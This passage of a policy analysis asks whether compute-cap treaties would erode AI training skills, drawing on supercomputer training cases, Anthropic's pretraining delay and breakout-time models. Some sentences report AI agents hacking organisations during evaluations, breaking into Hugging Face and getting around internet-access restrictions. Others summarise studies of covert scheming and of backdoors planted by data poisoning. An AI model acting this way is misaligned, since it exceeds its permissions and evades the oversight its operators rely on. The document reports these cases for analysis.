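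Dash and colleagues expected learning problems if they used much more of Frontier. Their chips worked far better with at least one text sample each per step, so using a large part of the machine could require a batch of more than 8,000 samples. That was roughly the largest batch size they knew of in open language models, and training might diverge above it.

The ten steps took very little compute. Assuming 1,600 samples of 2,048 tokens per step, the total was:

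6 × 10¹² × (10 × 1,600 × 2,048) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the approval threshold for training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A team could practise splitting a trillion-parameter model across a very large machine and stay far below every FLOP limit in the draft. The draft's research restrictions might still forbid the exercise if its purpose was to make training more efficient.

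### A complete model in Switzerland

CSCS and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, went much further with Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice that of DeepSeek's V3 and nearly seven times the cap in the draft treaty. The team started with 2,048 chips and later doubled the number.

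It was the first time anyone had trained a language model at this scale on Alps. Early runs varied widely in speed and often had to restart. Coles and colleagues trace the trouble to many separate faults, including these:

| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The network slowed down in large jobs | Urgent control messages waited behind ordinary traffic | Engineers changed the communication library to send them separately |
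| Servers crashed during long jobs | The Linux kernel had a timing bug that developers had fixed in 2022, but not in the version on Alps | Engineers added the fix to Nvidia's driver |
| Chips ran out of memory | Linux kept copies of files in the chips' own memory | Engineers cleared the copies before each job and rejected servers with too little free memory |
| Large jobs crashed at the start | An Nvidia program that prepares code for the chips failed at random | Engineers installed a newer version |
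| Training speed rose and fell | Other users' jobs competed for the same disks | Engineers moved the data to solid-state storage |

None of these faults is specific to language, and an engineer who had only run simulations could have diagnosed most of them. Coles and colleagues conclude that stability and performance depended more on such interactions than on the model's architecture. Most of the team work on infrastructure, which may incline them to this view, but the faults they list support it.

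Other problems were less familiar. When researchers checked which websites had opted out of AI training, the traffic from the centre looked like an attack and set off alarms at internet providers. Storage trouble that the engineers thought they had solved came back when they trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, because it processed text faster and so needed data faster.

AI researchers in the project, not the centre's infrastructure staff, designed the model and chose the settings. The loss curve had no major spikes, and the only invalid value probably came from a hardware fault. But the researchers had no time in the schedule to work out how the learning rate should change with model size, and they suspect they set it too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. They also tried 8-bit arithmetic, which made training 26 percent faster, but the loss jumped after about 300 billion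 tokens, so they went back to an earlier state and continued in 16 bits. DeepSeek had already trained V3 largely in 8 bits, so the Swiss team was still behind in 8-bit training.

On 4,096 chips, the model processed 723 tokens per second on each chip. The utilization follows from the compute per token:

(6.74 × 10²⁴ / 15 × 10¹²) × 723 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

This is about 33 percent of an H100's peak, similar to the result on Frontier. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million chip-hours. *Apertus* gives 90 days on 4,096 chips as a realistic time for the whole run, or 8.8 million chip-hours. About a third of that time is an allowance for overheads such as failures and restarts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to four times as many chips, it spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. The two teams may have counted overheads differently, but Meta's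 experience probably explains part of the gap between their overheads.

### Aurora and the American laboratories

A team from Intel, which makes Aurora's accelerators, has trained language models on Aurora. Each accelerator has two parts, called tiles, that the software treats as separate chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained on 4 trillion tokens with 3,072 tiles. Both have 1.3 billion active parameters, so each took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train. The draft treaty would permit a run of that size with approval.

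The team also partly trained a model with 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. It tested this model on up to 12,288 tiles, about a tenth of Aurora. At that size, each tile was about 90 percent as productive as in a 384-tile job. The paper does not report what share of peak speed the training reached, so the result is not directly comparable with those from Frontier and Alps.

Vooturi and colleagues built a good deal of operating experience into their software. Each job starts with spare servers, and if a server fails, the program restarts automatically without it. The program also checks every tile for invalid numbers, because a faulty server can keep running and ruin the parameters. It alternates between two checkpoints, so a crash while saving one leaves the other intact. A returning team could use these tools even if nobody remembered the failures that prompted them.

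Intel's engineers did this work, while Argonne provided the machine and support. Argonne is also developing language models for science through its own project, AuroraGPT. The US Department of Energy, which owns Aurora and Frontier, now runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission is meant to combine the national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for scientific AI. If the mission continued under a cap, more of the laboratories' staff would probably learn to train models as well as run simulations.

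Public machines have many users, so a team may get a small part of one for weeks or a large part for a short test. *Aurora-M* (2024), which describes a language model unrelated to the Aurora machine, reports a 48-day run on 128 of LUMI's accelerators, about 1 percent of the total. Apertus was unusual because its team had thousands of chips for months.

### How quickly simulation skills convert

None of these teams reports how long it took to reach good utilization, but the Swiss dates allow a rough estimate. Preparation began in 2024, and large-scale pretraining lasted from March to early August 2025. The published comparison of speeds before and after the main fixes comes from jobs on 2,048 chips. The team moved to 4,096 chips after 4.4 trillion tokens, which would take 2,048 chips about a month at full speed. Most of the improvement therefore probably came within roughly the first two months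 of large-scale training.

The project took less than two years from the first preparations to the finished model. The centre already had an AI platform in early use in 2023 and had help from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps. A centre without such partners might need longer. Teams that failed would also be less likely to publish an account, so this one success can't be treated as an average.

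A second attempt should be easier, because several of the fixes are now in standard software. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same institutions trained the old models further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the large one and 4 trillion for the small one, and added reinforcement learning. Much of the original team had stayed together, since the first eight people listed on the paper by Coles and colleagues, all from CSCS, also contributed to the new version.

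The draft treaty would prohibit this kind of upkeep because it limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. By the usual formula, the additional pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the large model and 1.9 × 10²³ for the small one. With approval, though, the team could train a new 8-billion-parameter model on the full 15 trillion tokens, which would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That run would still involve the data work and most of the software, but on fewer chips or for a shorter time.

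Reinforcement learning gave the centre's engineers more practice with faults that depend on scale. In one case, programs on the same server sometimes chose the same network port, which caused a conflict. At small scale the chance was only about 0.6 percent. If each server has that chance independently, the chance of at least one conflict among 256 servers is:

1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.79

Coles and colleagues report roughly 78 percent. Engineers who maintain large machines learn to expect this fault whatever program they are running, while someone who had worked on ten servers might never have seen it.

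The ratings below are inferences from these cases. The first column covers staff who only run simulations. The second covers a centre that also works with AI researchers to train models below the cap and test larger ones for a few steps.

| Skill | Simulations only | With some AI training | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Not at all | Fully | Simulations need no training text, but a permitted 8-billion-parameter model can use 15 trillion tokens |
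| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Not at all | Fully | AI researchers do this work, mostly on small models |
| Distributed training software | Partly | Fully | Simulations also divide work among thousands of chips, and short tests can split a very large model |
| Kernels and number formats | Partly | Fully | Simulation staff write fast routines, but mainly for more precise arithmetic |
| Cluster operation | Fully | Fully | Thousands of chips and a fast network need constant care, though the largest AI clusters are bigger |
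| Managing a long run | Slightly | Partly | Simulations need checkpoints and restarts but have no loss curve, and a cap keeps long training runs small |
| Evaluation | Not at all | Partly | Physical checks say nothing about a language model, and small models cannot do the hardest tasks |
| Coordinating a large team | Partly | Partly | Centres bring together users, engineers and manufacturers, but seldom for one run that lasts months |

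### Supercomputers under a treaty

Four of the 2,688 servers in Alps are enough to reach the draft treaty's size limit for unmonitored clusters, so all the machines described here would need monitoring. Inspectors could then stop a forbidden training run, but the engineers would still know how to operate the machine.

Some of the draft's other tools would work badly here. Slow cables, for example, would cripple simulations as well as training. Inspectors could instead disable 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which would make training on Alps many times slower but allow 64-bit simulations to continue. The restriction would also hamper permitted scientific AI models and any simulation that uses less precise numbers.

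Inspectors would have to watch what the machine was running as well as count its servers. Scher and colleagues describe monitoring that starts by checking whether chips are running existing AI models or training new ones, but a simulation does neither. A server's use can also change quickly. CSCS, for example, temporarily expanded its AI section to finish Apertus on time. Governments that simulate nuclear weapons on such machines would also be reluctant to show foreign inspectors the code.

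Research restrictions would be hard to apply to the engineers' ordinary work. The network fix that helped Apertus went into a general communication library, where it can also benefit simulations on similar machines. Banning such improvements would hold back climate science, but if they were allowed, the software that large training runs need would keep getting better.

People with these skills also work in more countries than the leading AI companies do. Switzerland had no frontier AI laboratory, but its public institutions trained a model with far more compute than the proposed cap would allow. A treaty body that tracked only former AI company staff would miss many of the engineers who could run a large cluster.

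## Safety research and the staff moved into it

A laboratory that could no longer train larger models would need other work for the people who trained them, and safety research is an obvious choice. Safety researchers use the same chips, and often the same software, as the people who make models more capable. But some do almost everything a training engineer does, while others never change a model's parameters.

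### Four kinds of safety research

In a safety evaluation, researchers give a finished model a task and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. In red-teaming, they deliberately try to provoke that behaviour. Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in 2026 and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's compute for these runs is not public, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If each run took a million tokens on a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, at two operations per active parameter per token, the total would be:

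141,000 × 10⁶ × 2 × (37 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²² FLOP

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no FLOP limit on this work, because it is inference. The researchers would learn a lot about evaluating models but little about training them.

Some evaluators do train models. Before OpenAI released the parameters of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could at biology and hacking. An inspector who saw only the code and the data would have had trouble telling this test from an attempt to build a weapon.

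Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They run text through it and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Many then train an auxiliary model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few recognisable features, such as "this text is about law". For a model like V3, with 7,168 numbers per token at two bytes each, the activations of a single layer over a billion tokens fill about 14 terabytes.

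Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of such tools for language models with up to 27 billion parameters, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The company reported that the first *Gemma Scope*, in 2024, used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That averages about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each of its more than 400 autoencoders, so none would need approval under the draft treaty unless inspectors counted them as one run. The engineers practise moving very large amounts of data between chips and disks, but each model they train is small.

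Alignment training trains a model to behave as its developers intend. For example, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote rules against covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. They fine-tuned models on examples of reasoning about the rules and then applied reinforcement learning. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards. The engineering is the same as in other post-training, and the draft treaty would apply the same limit of 10²³ FLOP to both.

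Researchers who study pretraining data have to pretrain new models, because they want to know how a model would have turned out if it had read something else. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject later, even with 300 million tokens of text about it. The usual formula gives the size of each full run:

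6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is more than twice the draft treaty's approval threshold. The draft also lists data curation among the methods it controls, so the team might have needed permission to test its filter.

### Anthropic's delay

The closest real case to a laboratory moving its training staff into safety work came in late 2026. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down. According to the passage quoted in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the start moves by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to improve the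 model's alignment and protect its weights (its parameters) from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

Anthropic had already told investors, in the share prospectus it made public on October 26, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to improve security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company described this as a business risk, warning that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer safety measures, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports.

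Anthropic continued most of its other work, including selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says the smaller-scale research will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, gives a sense of how much of the lost time a company could recover. Suppose the delayed run would have taken 100 days, and the company's methods improve at one of these rates during the six-week delay. At the slowest rate, the same result would take 88 days, recovering 12 of the 42 days lost. At the fastest, it would take 62 days, recovering 38. Amodei's "far from all" fits the slow end better. The calculation is only illustrative, since the estimates reflect research at every scale, including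 runs that a cap would forbid.

In recent months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Rojas describes these moves as indefinite. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that more than 100 others were now following, including some senior technical team leaders. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, Fortune (2026) reported, but they probably had less experience of large training runs to lose.

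Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to make models better aligned, which is close to what people from those teams did before. The company has also built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and is replacing outside software with its own. Engineers who set up such a cluster have to get chips, storage and a network working together, and the next large training run may use what they build. But Claude is helping to write the replacement software, so staff may get less practice than one would expect from the amount of new code.

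Other moves, such as to security work, would take people further from training. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A pretraining specialist who spent three years on work like that would use few of her old skills, though she would still have access to colleagues, code and records from the earlier runs. The company could call her back in a day, which would be harder if she had left for another employer.

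Anthropic still needs people with frontier training skills. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the company's research in autumn 2026. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

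The case shows how a laboratory redeploys its staff when it postpones a large run, but six weeks is too short to show whether their skills would fade over years. Anthropic's staff also expected to train the next model soon, and no inspector limited what they could do in the meantime. During a long halt with no restart date, people might have less reason to practice on old problems or stay with the company.

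### Whether outsiders could check it

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the plan and the change. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but says the dates "still belong to Anthropic".

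A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises a different doubt, that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the time and computing power on post-training them anyway. Another commenter replies that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus told investors it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, which makes the first commenter's doubt harder to dismiss. With several models in progress at once, many engineers would have had other training work to do during the gap.

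METR's review ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Tech Trenches, and ended before the run was due to start, so METR could not have observed the delay. McCandlish concedes that Anthropic redacted much of METR's report and that this makes the work harder to check. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who are supposed to have the same access as employees, but the blogger thezvi says they are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

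### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed incidents and stopped different kinds of work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. This pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28. The August pause did not cover all training, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

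The September pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). On this wording, staff could still work with less capable models, but they lost some safety research as well as training, because testing a model that uses tools can itself be dangerous. An exemption for safety research would have been of limited use to evaluators.

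### Which skills safety work exercises

The ratings below are inferences based on the assumption that the draft treaty's FLOP limits apply to safety research as they do to other work. They cover the researchers, not the staff who maintain their machines. Security work has its own column because Anthropic moved people into it too.

| Skill | Evaluation | Interpretability | Alignment training | Pretraining-data studies | Security |
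|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Slightly | Slightly | Partly | Fully | Not at all |
| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Not at all | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not at all |
| Distributed training software | Slightly | Partly | Fully | Partly | Partly |
| Kernels and number formats | Not at all | Slightly | Fully | Slightly | Slightly |
| Cluster operation | Slightly | Partly | Partly | Slightly | Partly |
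| Managing a long run | Not at all | Slightly | Partly | Partly | Not at all |
| Evaluation | Fully | Partly | Fully | Partly | Slightly |
| Coordinating a large team | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Slightly | Partly |

Alignment training gets the same ratings as other post-training. Data studies get lower ratings than ordinary small-model training on architecture, kernels and cluster operation, because researchers who want to isolate the effect of the data have good reason to keep the rest of the training recipe as standard as possible.

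The amount of practice a whole laboratory gets from this also depends on how many people and chips it assigns to safety. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety, and 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the same range of 6 to 12 percent but says the compute went to "safety monitoring", which would be a narrower category.

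A small share can still pay for a lot of training. Six percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 would be $300 million, enough for more than 200 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a laboratory like Anthropic kept all its research chips under a halt and used them only for safety, its safety teams would have nearly 17 times as much compute and might propose much larger experiments.

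### The dilemma for a halt

If a treaty exempted safety research, that research would keep teams in practice at training models, but banning it would seem to defeat the purpose of stopping. Amodei delayed his company's training run mainly to gain time for security and alignment, and he would have gained little if his staff had been barred from training models for alignment during the delay.

The objection to a ban is weaker for people who want a halt for its own sake. On MIRI's view of superintelligence, a halt would be worth having even if safety researchers learned nothing during it. But a halt without safety research would have to last indefinitely or end with the world no better prepared than before.

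The objection to an exemption depends on whether safety projects need to exceed the FLOP limits. Evaluators and interpretability researchers can do most of their work on existing models without changing them. Alignment researchers could train those models up to the ordinary post-training limit, and the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* were well below the cap on new models. If safety teams had to obey the same limits as everyone else, their work would give engineers little practice beyond what they already got from permitted post-training and small models.

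Some safety questions do call for larger runs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that planting about 250 harmful documents in the training data was enough to create a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of size. The largest runs used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so the result doesn't show whether the number stays as low for frontier models. The direct way to find out is to pretrain one. A team allowed to do that would exercise all eight skills and end up with a new frontier model.

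An exemption based on purpose would also be hard to police, because safety methods often make models more useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Amodei co-wrote, grew partly out of concern about AI safety. Companies later used its method to turn language models into popular chatbots.

Anthropic has now adopted a similar rule for itself. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but it will allow alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which category work falls into. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this. A treaty inspector would face the same problem, but with people who might want to break the treaty. The inspector would find it easier to count the FLOP used in a run than to establish why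 a laboratory wanted to do it.

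## What retained skill does to breakout time

Most of the work allowed under a cap keeps engineers in practice at some part of a frontier training run, but little of it lets them practise a whole run. A government that decided to break the agreement would have to fill the gaps in its engineers' skills before or during the forbidden run. The delay this caused would depend on what else the government had to wait for.

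### A simple formula

Breakout time has four main parts:

T = max(H, S) + R + F

H is the time needed to prepare the hardware, which could mean reconnecting a cluster or rebuilding a chip industry. S is the time needed to prepare the team by bringing people back together, updating the software and doing test runs. A government can work on both at once, so only the longer of the two adds to breakout time. R is the length of the successful training run, and F is the time lost to failed attempts.

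The numbers that follow are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose the forbidden run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the top of the range that Epoch AI's figures imply for GPT-4.5, and the government has 200,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization:

R = 5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or 73 days

Suppose also that each attempt fails with probability p, on average halfway through, and that the team then starts again from the beginning. It can expect p/(1 − p) failures before it succeeds, each costing half of R:

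F = 0.5R × p/(1 − p)

That comes to about 9 days if p is 0.2 and 55 days if p is 0.6. The next table compares a practised team (two weeks to get ready, p = 0.2) with an unpractised one (twelve months, p = 0.6).

| Time to ready the hardware | Practised team | Unpractised team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 112 days | 493 days | 381 days |
| 4 months | 202 days | 493 days | 291 days |
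| 12 months | 447 days | 493 days | 46 days |
| 10 years | 3,732 days | 3,778 days | 46 days |

Skill matters most when the hardware has survived. If the chips are ready within a month, the unpractised team takes 16 months and the practised one less than four. If the government first needs a year to build a data center, the unpractised team can use that year to prepare, and only its extra failures still delay it. If rebuilding takes ten years, those failures add about 1 percent to the total time.

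### How far to trust the illustration

The last row probably understates the effect of lost skill. Nobody could stay in practice for ten years without large clusters, and many of the original engineers would have retired or moved to other work. A team might also be unable to prepare properly until it had the machines. H and S would then add up instead of overlapping, and the unpractised team would take 4,143 days, 11 percent longer than the practised one.

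Two weeks is probably too little time to prepare, even for a team in full practice. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. The new model needed more chips than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, so the engineers had to train it across several. If every team needed six months to prepare for a run of a new size, the practised team's total in the first row would rise from 112 to 264 days. Twelve months for an unpractised team to prepare is also a guess, though the Swiss team that trained Apertus took less than two years from its first preparations to a finished model, including the run.

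Skill also affects R. If the unpractised team reached 20 percent utilization instead of 40, both the run and the failed attempts would take twice as long, and the team's total in the first row would rise from 493 to 621 days. Reaching 40 percent on 200,000 chips would take skill, because downtime counts against utilization. If failures came twice as often as in Meta's tests on about 100,000 chips, a fully synchronous job on 200,000 would stop every nine minutes and make almost no progress. During a pause, a laboratory could preserve software that works around failures, but somebody would still have to adapt it to a new cluster.

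F can vary widely around its average. At p = 0.6, the team has a 22 percent chance of failing at least three times, and three failures would typically add 110 days. At p = 0.2, the chance is under 1 percent. A government that needed the model by a certain date might care more about this risk than about the average.

The time lost also depends heavily on how soon the team notices a fault. The SmolLM3 team found its worst error less than a tenth of the way through the planned run. If the unpractised team failed as often but noticed each time after a tenth of the run, it would lose 11 days instead of 55. The study of airline pilots suggests that people out of practice are slow to diagnose unfamiliar faults, so late discovery is a real risk. But teams also learn from failure. If each failed attempt halved the chance that the next one would fail, the expected loss would be about 30 days.

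### Estimates that start from the hardware

Scher and colleagues compare a breakout with existing chips, which might be too quick, to a decade or more of rebuilding without them. These cases resemble the first and last rows of the table. Their draft treaty keeps the chips and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules. Under such a treaty, how practised the team is could matter a great deal, since the unpractised team in the first row spends 365 of its 493 days getting ready.

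*AI breakout time* sets a target of two to three years mainly to ensure that the actual breakout time is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react. With the chips in place, the practised team in the illustration would need much less than a year. The unpractised team would need more than a year, but still less than the target. Lost skill alone would therefore be a weak basis for an agreement with this aim.

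The post proposes controlling breakout time by limiting chips and the models that people may keep. For example, a pause that allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed only the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. These limits slow both skilled and unskilled teams. In the illustration, halving the number of chips would lengthen the practised team's breakout time from 112 to 194 days.

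Finke also starts from the hardware when he recommends four months' notice before withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data center. The notice period should be short enough for members to stay ahead of that country. The fastest gigawatt-scale site yet planned would take twelve months to build, but Finke uses the shorter record for any frontier data center. Four months is fairly short by diplomatic standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

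This reasoning assumes that the members could restart quickly. If their engineers needed twelve months to get ready, they might fall behind even with four months' notice. Skill loss delays the countries that respond to a breakout as well as the country that starts it.

Finke also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare. In the illustration, an unpractised team that completed its twelve months of preparation before the agreement expired would need 158 days afterwards, compared with 493 if it started from nothing. If an agreement has a known end date, developers could therefore avoid most of the delay that faded skills would otherwise cause, without breaking its rules.

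### Gan's agreement clock

In Gan's model, the longer a pause lasts, the less time the trailing country, or follower, needs to catch the halted leader. Gan uses this to ask how long the two rivals would voluntarily keep pausing. A follower that secretly resumes progresses by doing its own research and picking up methods the leader has already developed. Gan calls the second source "diffusion" and assumes it closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

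Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but a smaller share as the gap closes. The final part of catching up depends mainly on the follower's own research, so erasing a six-month lead takes twelve months at the start of the pause. Research capacity doubles every twelve months, more slowly than the stock of compute, because quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research.

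Gan then asks whether the follower would want to cheat. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. Let w be the window for finding out, in months, and m the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce. The chance of not being found out in time is e⁻ᵐʷ, so cheating does not pay if:

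e⁻ᵐʷ × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Neither will therefore pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Combining the two limits gives the shortest window that still allows a voluntary agreement:

w = 0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

By 18.9 months into the pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

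The threshold is only meant to deter secret programs. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would catch about 32 percent of them in time, and Gan notes that the other 68 percent would succeed. Governments would need far more monitoring to make a secret program unlikely to succeed.

The date also depends heavily on inputs Gan chose for the example. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, though in his calibration, a leader overtaken by a follower that cheats from the first day still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts.

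Gan's model leaves out skill loss, so its parameter for the follower's baseline research speed stays fixed throughout the pause. This may suit his scenario, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, because engineers' lost practice would matter less if AI already did most of the engineering. Lost practice could matter more in a pause that began earlier.

The model can represent skill loss as a fall in the follower's basic research speed. To keep the window at twelve months, that speed would have to halve every year, cancelling the growth in research capacity. If it halved only once, it would undo one year of that growth. After two years of the pause, the follower would then need 8.6 months to catch up instead of 5.7, and cooperation would still be possible. Nobody knows whether research skills would fade that much, and the calculation assumes that the follower would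 not regain them during its secret program.

Faded skills could also slow the leader's restart. In Gan's main example, the leader restarts immediately. If it needed one month, the last date for cooperation would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needed two, to month 10.9. If skill loss cut the follower's research speed by a quarter and the leader could still restart immediately, then by Gan's equations the date would move from month 18.9 to about month 23.9. If the leader also needed two months to restart, the date would be about month 15.9, three months earlier than with no skill loss.

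So if the planned response to cheating is to resume the race, an agreement could become less stable as both sides lose their training skills. Scher and colleagues would instead respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and in the worst case by disrupting the project. A government can do all of these without a practised training team, so it would benefit from the cheater's lost skills without being held back by the loss of its own.

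### What else could erode a pause

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but does not include the survival of training skills. He groups them into failures to track hardware, cheaper or less visible training, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. Several would reduce a term in the breakout formula. For example, H could be close to zero if a country already had many untracked chips.

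Better algorithms would shorten R. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, after three years the run in the illustration would take 2.7 days instead of 73. With the chips ready in a month, the practised team would finish in about 33 days and the unpractised one in about 370, making the practised team eleven times as fast instead of about four. In a long pause with unrestricted research, team preparation could account for nearly all of the delay for a country that had kept its chips. The government might use the saved computing time to train a stronger model instead, which would make R longer again.

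If AI systems could automate AI research, they could also shorten S and narrow the gap between practised and unpractised teams. Barnett points out that rules aimed at human researchers would then be much less effective.

Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. He considers algorithmic progress and the creation of catastrophically dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware difficult. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them. Training skill is probably among the more reversible factors, because it tends to fade without practice, unlike a published algorithm, and people can rebuild it.

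A successful breakout would be very hard to undo. Nobody can reliably prove that a country has deleted every copy of a model, and running one takes so few chips that other countries would have to watch far smaller clusters than before. A long breakout time is therefore valuable mostly because it gives other countries a chance to act before the training run ends.

### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, a country announces that it is leaving the agreement or visibly begins forbidden work, so the other countries can use the whole of T to respond. In a covert breakout, they lose the time it takes them to discover the project. If the practised team in the first row of the table needed 112 days and the other countries took 60 to notice, they would have 52 days left to respond, compared with 433 if the team were unpractised.

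Scher and colleagues note that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. A country that openly left the agreement could use the data centers it had already declared, so its chips might be ready within weeks. An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, notes that a large training cluster has obvious power and cooling needs, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs. Other governments could see the site without knowing what it was being used for.

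A covert project would probably have far fewer chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the agreement in *AI 2040*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. In their summary of a podcast about the same plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That comparison would be less reassuring in a complete halt, because the secret project would only have to pass a frontier that had stopped moving.

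With a tenth as many chips, the run in the illustration would take 731 days. If the hardware were again ready in a month, the practised team would finish in 852 days, or 2.3 years, and the unpractised one in 1,644 days, or 4.5 years. In the open case, the unpractised team lost most of its extra time preparing, but here it would lose more of it to failed attempts, because losing half of a two-year run means losing a year.

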